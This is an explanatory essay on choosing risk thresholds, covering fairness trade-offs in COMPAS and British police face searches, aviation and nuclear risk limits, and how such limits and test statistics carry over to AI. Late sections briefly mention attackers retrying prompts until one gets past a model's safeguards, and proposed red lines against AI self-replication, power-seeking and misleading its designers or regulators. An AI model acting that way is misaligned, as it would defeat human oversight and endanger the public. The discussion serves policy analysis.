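Selection rates don't measure whether decisions were correct. One could instead require that a system make mistakes equally often in each group, or that a flag be equally likely to be correct in each group. These requirements conflict in most real cases, even though both seem minimal.

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that these ratings meant nearly the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants who received them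 and 59% of the white ones reoffended.

Both sets of figures were correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained how in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, and FNR the share of true cases that the system misses. Let PPV be the predictive value, meaning the share of flags that are correct. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

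The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. It raises (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms for every correct flag, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the total number of false alarms. Dividing that total by the number of harmless people, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the system finds 70% of the true cases, and 70% of its flags are correct.

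| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Harmless people flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Harmless people in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If the system flagged harmless people in group B at the same 30% rate, while still finding 70% of the true cases there, it would flag 240 harmless people. Only 140 of its 380 flags in group B, or 37%, would then be correct.

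Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, with no cut-off at all, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for scores that are calibrated within each group, and for the same average score across groups, both among true cases (call it y) and among harmless people (x). Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of true cases, so

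p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for every group, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict.

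The kind of equality that matters more depends partly on whose position one takes. A judge wants a high rating to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly rated dangerous. Critics of equal error rates point out that these rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, so they can differ between groups even when a system treats people with the same risk alike.

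That defence assumes accurate base rates. Courts record arrests and convictions, not crimes, so if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data overstate that group's base rate, and a score calibrated to those data will overstate it too. It is mathematically impossible to have every kind of equality at once, but this does not justify any particular gap in error rates.

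### One cut-off, separate cut-offs or a constraint

If scores are calibrated in every group and each type of error does the same harm whoever suffers it, the cost formula gives everybody the same cut-off. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) used the Broward County data to estimate the effects of departing from that cut-off. When they required equal false positive rates across groups and kept the share of defendants detained at 30%, violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7%, and 14% of those detained were people whom a single cut-off would have released.

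Setting a separate cut-off for each group can equalise whichever rate the decision-maker chooses. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, tested this on American credit scores. Approving the same share of reliable borrowers in each racial group kept about 93% of the lender's maximum profit. Also equalising the approval rate among unreliable borrowers lowered that figure to about 80%.

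The objection is that two people with the same risk can then get different decisions because of their group. Under the cost formula, flagging members of one group at a 50% risk and members of another at 20% treats a missed case as being as bad as one false alarm in the first group and four in the second. Anyone defending those weights would have to do so openly, and could argue, for instance, that false alarms do more damage to people whom the police already stop often.

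The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it illegal for American employers to "use different cutoff scores" for employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race-norming, in which state employment offices ranked applicants only against others of their own race.

Employers can also break the law by discarding test results because pass rates differ between groups. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam. On the version for captains, 16 of 25 white candidates passed, compared with three of eight Black candidates and three of eight Hispanic candidates, so the pass rate for each minority group was 0.59 times the white rate. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong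 evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

The Court left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test. An employer can do so with a constraint, by choosing the cheapest procedure that applies equally to everyone and keeps the gap between groups within a chosen bound. In the example with pass rates of 60% for men and 40% for women, suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. A common cut-off would have to fall until about 82% of men and 65% of women passed before the ratio of pass rates reached 0.8. If the groups were equally large, the employer would be accepting nearly three-quarters of applicants instead of half.

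A different test may achieve the same ratio between groups with less loss of accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that developers can often build several models with similar accuracy but different gaps between groups. Employers have a legal reason to look for models with smaller gaps, because under Title VII an employer that refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can lose in court.

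### Face searches in Britain's Police National Database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Cognitec software scores how alike two faces are, and the search returns only photographs that reach a set score, called the match threshold. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match, and they may treat it only as a lead.

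*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, describes the test. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. Any result from the second set of searches is a false match, which can make an uninvolved person in the database a suspect.

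| Match threshold | Correct person found | False matches: white | False matches: Asian | False matches: Black | False matches: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a cut-off of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match about 10% of the time. The rate was 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 also had more false matches than older people. The sample included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but chance cannot explain a gap this large.

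Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. At 0.85, the groups differed little in either false matches or correct identifications, and the National Physical Laboratory judged the differences in false matches not statistically significant. On these photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have reduced correct identifications by 1.6 per 100 searches for people in the database.

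False match rates differed between groups because the software was worse at telling some groups' faces apart, which a better algorithm can correct. Unequal base rates do not explain the gaps, since each rate counts only searches for people who were not in the database and so does not depend on how many suspects were in it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

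Each group's share of false matches also depends on whom police search for. When the laboratory weighted its searches to match arrest figures and set the threshold at 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the top-ranked false matches, although they were about 7% of the people arrested. Black women made up 9%, compared with 1% of arrests. The real database does not hold equal numbers from each group, so the actual shares will differ.

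Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced bias, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

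A count of leads is a poor measure of effectiveness because it includes false leads. If police photographs gave the same results as the laboratory's and the higher setting was 0.90, the software would still have found about 92% of the suspects who were in the database. The lower setting could then have added only about one correct match per 100 searches, and the other 41 or so extra results would have been false. Real photographs are often much worse than the laboratory's, and poor images lower the scores of correct matches, so the forces may well have lost more good leads than this at the higher setting. They could have checked by counting how many leads at each setting proved correct, but the published accounts don't include such a count.

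The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The government's *Summary* gives the chance of finding a person who is in the database as over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate. If the same holds for the figure in the *Summary*, the police are using a setting at which the false match rate for Black women in the test was about 10% or higher.

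A chief constable is responsible for setting the number for all police forces on behalf of the NPCC, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias until late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

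The main safeguard at a low threshold is the officer who checks the match. Inspectors found in November 2026 that this check sometimes failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers relied on one too heavily and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users searching with blurred pictures. A year earlier, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

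Searches now return matches more often than before the brief change. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the inspectors reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is consistent with a low threshold, although the inspectors may have counted matches differently from the NPCC.

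The government announced legislation on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent bias tests, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. It also describes a replacement algorithm, available to forces from 2027, as "without bias". In an answer in March, the minister had said only that the new algorithm can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. Chief constables will still choose the setting unless the new code prescribes one.

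## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

British police chiefs can count lost leads and false matches when they choose a threshold for face searches. Disasters that have never happened can't be counted, so a limit on their probability needs another basis. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used such limits for decades. Despite their apparent precision, the limits came from rough estimates, comparisons with everyday dangers and judgements about what engineers could achieve.

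### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation's best-known limit goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British regulators had to certify. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets out their reasoning. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. All such faults together should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight-hours. Adding up every hazard to check this proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

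10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight-hour

The limit on catastrophic aircraft failures was calculated from a past accident rate, a rough guess and a round number. An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk originally allowed. American guidance has used much the same figures since 1982. The FAA keeps them because aircraft that follow its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service, which is now a better reason to trust the limit than the original calculation.

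The limit also applies only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA also considers it currently infeasible to calculate how often crews and mechanics will make mistakes.

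The guidance allows milder failures to happen more often. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins is allowed about once in 100,000 flight-hours, and one that could kill or seriously injure a few people about once in 10 million. Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100.

### Tolerable and acceptable risk in British nuclear regulation

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE, which then licensed British nuclear sites, did so in 1988. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit and trust somebody to control it and keep reducing it.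 They accept a risk when they are content to leave it much as it is.

HSE set two risk thresholds. Above the upper threshold, an operator must reduce the risk or stop, even if this puts it out of business. Below the lower one, the regulator does not ask for further improvements. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

| Risk of death per year for one person | What HSE used it for | Where it came from |
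|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a worker should bear | The risk in the most dangerous sizeable occupations, such as coalface mining and roofing |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should bear from any large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' figure, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for new nuclear stations | A proposal by Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point |
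| 1 in 1,000,000 | The "broadly acceptable" level | A risk that does not change people's behaviour, about the same as that of electrocution at home |

HSE protected the public more strictly than workers because workers know the risks and have some choice, whereas people who live near a plant do not. That is a reason for a lower limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit is exactly ten times lower. HSE adopted the benchmark for new stations partly because they could broadly achieve it, but declined to impose it on every large plant in the country.

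ALARP requires an operator to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 500 people, and a new valve would halve that chance. On average the valve would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, or two over 40 years. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million, so a £10 million valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "gross disproportion" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must buy the valve, because it costs less than £12 million. HSE expects the multiple to rise with the level of risk. The courts have never set the multiple, and neither the regulator nor the industry has asked them to.

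HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power. *Reducing risks, protecting people* describes more than 150 responses to HSE's consultation, mostly favourable. But "reasonably practicable" is vague, and many of those who spoke to Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) wanted to re-evaluate how people apply it. The taskforce concluded that current interpretations encourage risk aversion and add cost and delay. In March 2026 the UK government backed all 47 of the taskforce's final recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). The government also promised, in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), to convene independent experts on how to interpret the framework, without reducing protection for workers or the public.

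### Larger accidents at lower probability

Limits on the risk to one person can miss the danger to a crowd. HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant. Each shopper is there only briefly and so runs a tiny risk, but the shop is full of people, and a major accident would be a disaster. Regulators therefore also use a curve that shows how often accidents of each size may happen. If N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, the limit that a British committee used in a 1991 study of ports, roads and railways was

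F × N = 0.1

An accident that kills 500 or more people may then happen at most once in 5,000 years, and one that kills 5,000 or more at most once in 50,000 years.

The committee started from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where HSE had studied the danger to people living nearby. Safety improvements had cut the chance of a major accident there to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The committee took the Canvey results as the limit of tolerable risk, in effect making one community's remaining risk a standard for others. It defended this choice on the grounds that public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had already examined the Canvey work closely.

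The shape of the curve is also a choice. Under this formula, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so the committee gave no extra weight to deaths that happen together. HSE observes that people take many deaths in one disaster more seriously than the same number in separate accidents. A regulator who shared that view could require an accident ten times as large to be 100 times as rare, which would lower the limit for 5,000 deaths to once in 500,000 years.

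### Costs, comparisons and consent

Cost-benefit analysis starts from the fact that money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. A regulator who requires £100 million to be spent on preventing one death may be giving up 50 lives that the same money could save elsewhere. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends the method for this reason, but also tells officials to find out what the public is worried about.

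Cost-benefit analysis needs believable probabilities. If experts put the yearly chance of an accident between one in 1,000 and one in a million, the estimated benefit of preventing it varies a thousandfold. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found only limited use for such calculations in judging reactor designs, largely because estimates for rare, severe accidents were too inaccurate. The results also depend on the weight given to future deaths. At a discount rate of 3% to 4% a year, preventing a death 20 years from now counts for about half as much as preventing one today. HSE thought this reasonable for people already alive and more questionable for future generations. Adding up costs and benefits also ignores who bears the costs and who receives the benefits.

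In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour. He compared the death rate per hour of various activities with their benefits, measured by what people spent on them or earned from them. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times as high in voluntary activities, such as skiing, as in involuntary ones.

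Starr's method assumes that people approve of the risks they live with. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, and saw little relation between an activity's risks and its benefits. But they would accept more risk in return for greater benefits, and the level they would accept also depended on features such as whether people chose the risk. The study therefore undermines Starr's method more than his conclusions. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the basic objection doesn't depend on it, because someone may drive to work on a dangerous road only because there is no other route.

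HSE's figure for workers has the same weakness, since it depends on the risks that miners and roofers ran being tolerable themselves. Comparisons can also produce very different numbers. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter than the one for workers, while Starr's factor for involuntary risk was about 1,000. Comparisons also usually cover one new danger at a time, but twenty new technologies, each as risky as traffic, would together give everyone a 1 in 500 chance of dying each year.

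Researchers can also ask people directly what they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a traffic risk about 100 times lower than the present one. A new technology may therefore not satisfy people even if it is as safe as an older one they accept. But these answers were hypothetical and concerned a familiar kind of harm, so they are a weak guide to what people would accept from, say, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

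A third approach, based on consent, holds that a benefit to many people does not justify exposing someone to serious danger without their agreement. Applied strictly, this would forbid almost everything, including driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed the weaker condition that the exposure should be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The condition is attractive, but it does not provide a numerical threshold.

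British nuclear regulation combines these approaches, which makes it easier to defend than any one of them alone. The upper limit protects the person living nearest to the plant, regardless of how much electricity everyone else gets. Comparisons help to set that limit, and below it, ALARP weighs costs against benefits with a deliberate bias towards safety. A single "acceptable" level would excuse dangers that are cheap to remove, and ALARP addresses this flaw. An article from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, argues that no general level of acceptable risk can exist, because a risk that is easy to reduce is never acceptable.

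### How much evidence is enough

Even with an agreed limit, somebody has to decide when the evidence shows that a system meets it. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that such decisions involve values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

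The formula for choosing cut-offs is based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one would use this formula to hold back any model with at least a 1% chance of being dangerous. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad could agree about all the evidence and still consider a model with a 1% chance safe enough.

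Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, for example, and no single standard of proof would suit both uses. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about what the probability is. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is different from accepting a second hypothesis about its probability.

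Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values can enter before anyone calculates a probability, while scientists are still producing the data. In research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on different occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours will raise more false alarms but miss fewer cancers.

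AI testers face a similar choice when a model refuses a dangerous task, since it may be unable or unwilling to do it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do. This may overstate the model's abilities, but it reduces the risk of missing a dangerous one. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 test tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures, so whether it passes a 50% threshold depends on how testers count refusals. OpenAI's choice is defensible, as Martino Lena accepts, but a reader could easily mistake it for a purely technical one.

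Jeffrey's advice still helps here, because a company can publish both scores and let others decide how cautious to be. But testers also have to select the tasks and decide how hard to try to get a model to perform them before concluding that it can't, and the company cannot leave those choices to others.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by multiplying the failure rates of parts. In a simplified example from HSE, a reactor's main water pumps fail about once in 100 years, and its shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is one in 10 million a year. This method works only if analysts can list in advance the ways a system may fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes this as a poor assumption for language models used in open-ended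 settings.

At a meeting held by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute during the 2025 Paris AI summit, some participants pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. But even a new type of reactor has pumps and valves much like those in other plants, with known failure rates, whereas language models have no such parts. The UK's Health and Safety Executive was cautious even about ordinary software. In 1992 it thought that nobody could justifiably claim a failure rate lower than about one in 10,000 demands for a computer system in a reactor.

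Attackers make the estimates even less reliable. Unlike a pump, which cannot time its failure for when the shutdown system is broken, someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying prompts until one gets past its safeguards, then share it with others. A failure rate from ordinary use may therefore be a poor guide to deliberate misuse. HSE similarly admitted that its calculations could not rule out deliberate interference.

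AI systems also have no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If a model answers a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per query means one catastrophe a day on average. A yearly limit for each model avoids this problem, but the total risk then grows with the number of models.

HSE had the same difficulty with reactors. In 1988 it suggested a limit for a whole programme of them, but by 1992 it had concluded that it could not say how many reactors would be too many, partly because decisions about new stations come one at a time. It then applied a limit to each plant. It also could not include French reactors in its calculations, although an accident at one could affect southern Britain. A national AI regulator has much the same problem with models that foreign companies develop.

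Accident curves are difficult to use when the harm has no ceiling. Extended to the deaths of all eight billion people alive, the Canvey formula permits such an event no more than once in 80 billion years, and no test could show that a company meets that limit. Laws can avoid the problem by defining only the severity of a disaster, as California's does with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but they then set no limit on how likely such a disaster may be.

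The benefits and risks of AI may also fall on different people. HSE mentions a dam that endangers the people nearby while others farther away benefit. With AI, the distance can be much greater. A company earns money from its model and its customers get useful work done, but someone could use the model to attack a hospital's computers in a country where few people use the model. The hospital's patients can't vote for the government that regulates the company, and Hansson's condition of mutual advantage would be hard to meet.

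The structure of nuclear regulation transfers to AI better than its numbers do. ALARP can work without a precise probability, because an inspector can ask whether a company has left out a cheap, effective safeguard. The inspector still needs a standard of good practice to compare the company with. HSE could draw on decades of engineering experience. For frontier AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds little stable scientific consensus and some safety practices that may undermine established risk management.

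### What experts told the OECD survey

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by researchers from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Oxford, found that its 166 expert respondents largely favoured a structure like Britain's. The researchers invited 379 people in autumn 2024 and asked how far they agreed with 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of the respondents, 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society. Almost a third lived in the United States.

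The experts wanted one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (an average of 1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). For risks between the two, they thought companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They were less sure how to choose the thresholds. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received similar, moderate support. Starr's approach of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour averaged −0.02. About a third (32%) neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

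The respondents thought that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but were evenly balanced (0.00) on a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a threshold. They mainly doubted the risk estimates. One of the 45 people who answered a separate public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

Opinions on who should set thresholds were clearer.

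| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The sample may have favoured expert panels, because about 70% of the people invited belonged to an OECD network of experts who advise on AI policy. Private-sector respondents were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (an average of 0.5 against 1.33). That comparison is weak, because every private-sector average in the paper is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests that the group had only about a dozen people. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

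### Companies, governments and international agreements

Companies know the most about their models and can test them before anyone else sees them. They also have the most to gain from a lenient threshold. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set received the second-highest agreement score in the survey, 1.54. Governments can claim to act for the people at risk and can force companies to comply. But they have fewer technical staff, often depend on companies for access, and may also be lenient with an industry they hope will bring growth or military strength.

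HSE regarded its document as technical advice and thought that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Members of parliament could decide how much harm is tolerable without writing technical tests themselves. Specialists could then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, as Koessler and colleagues propose for AI.

Regulators and operators can also share the decision, as in Britain's offshore oil industry. After the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators set their own risk criteria, subject to scrutiny by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but that HSE propose the first one. HSE suggested that the refuge where workers shelter from a fire should fail less than once in 1,000 years. This let operators use what they knew, while HSE chose the starting point.

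The EU mostly lets AI companies decide how much risk to accept. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena points out that it still has to judge companies largely by criteria they wrote themselves. Lena proposes that the Commission list the points in a model's life where developers make value judgements, and require each developer to explain its choices. This would make companies easier to compare and challenge, but they would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

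The Seoul commitments of May 2024 let companies decide how much risk was acceptable. The 16 signatories promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds for severe risks. The companies' commitments gave the public something to hold them to, but were voluntary and carried no penalty. They also set no common level of risk, so a company could keep its promises with a threshold that its competitors, or the people at risk, would consider reckless.

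Campaigners for international red lines want governments to agree on some limits that no company may cross. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed five, which the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* lists. Under their proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions to unduly increase its power. No system should give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end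 of 2026.

Red lines don't require countries to agree on an exact probability, and countries that disagree about ordinary AI regulation may still all want to prevent a new biological weapon. But some of the proposed wording would be hard to enforce. "Unduly" is so broad that two governments could accept the rule and still disagree about how it applies in every case. The line on cyberattacks forbids an ability, which a model could have without ever attacking anyone, so inspectors would need to test models before release. The line on deception is even harder to check, because a model that crossed it would be good at misleading its testers.

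## How much testing shows that a system is within its limit

Rare failures are hard to check for, even in a system that doesn't mislead anyone, because it can pass a great many tests and still fail more often than its limit allows. A limit is useful only to the extent that people can check whether a system meets it. Simple statistics are enough to work out how much testing this takes.

### The rule of three

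Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which gets smaller as p rises. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

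p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials it has completed without a failure. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%. The true rate could still be higher, but a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the limit gives the number of failure-free trials that a tester needs.

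A test that allows no failures in 300 trials often rejects systems that are within the limit. A system that fails on average once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Even a system that fails once in 1,000 trials would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need either a system with a failure rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few failures.

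### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight-hours would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly that many.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether software engineers could avoid this. Their example is a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

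One possible shortcut is to measure how the failure rate falls as engineers fix the bugs that tests reveal, then extrapolate to estimate when it will be low enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

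Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computer take the majority answer. If each version makes an error once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make related mistakes. When researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. The rate of joint failures therefore has to be measured, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

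Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second. It would need just 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. They also pointed out that checking whether an output is correct may take longer than producing it. The same problem is familiar with language models, where testers can run thousands of copies at once but an expert may need an hour to judge a single answer about biology.

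### Exact intervals when some trials fail

Most tests of any length produce some failures. A common textbook formula puts an interval around the observed failure rate by assuming that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, which works badly when failures are few. With two failures in 50 trials, it gives a range from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, although the system could still fail in later trials.

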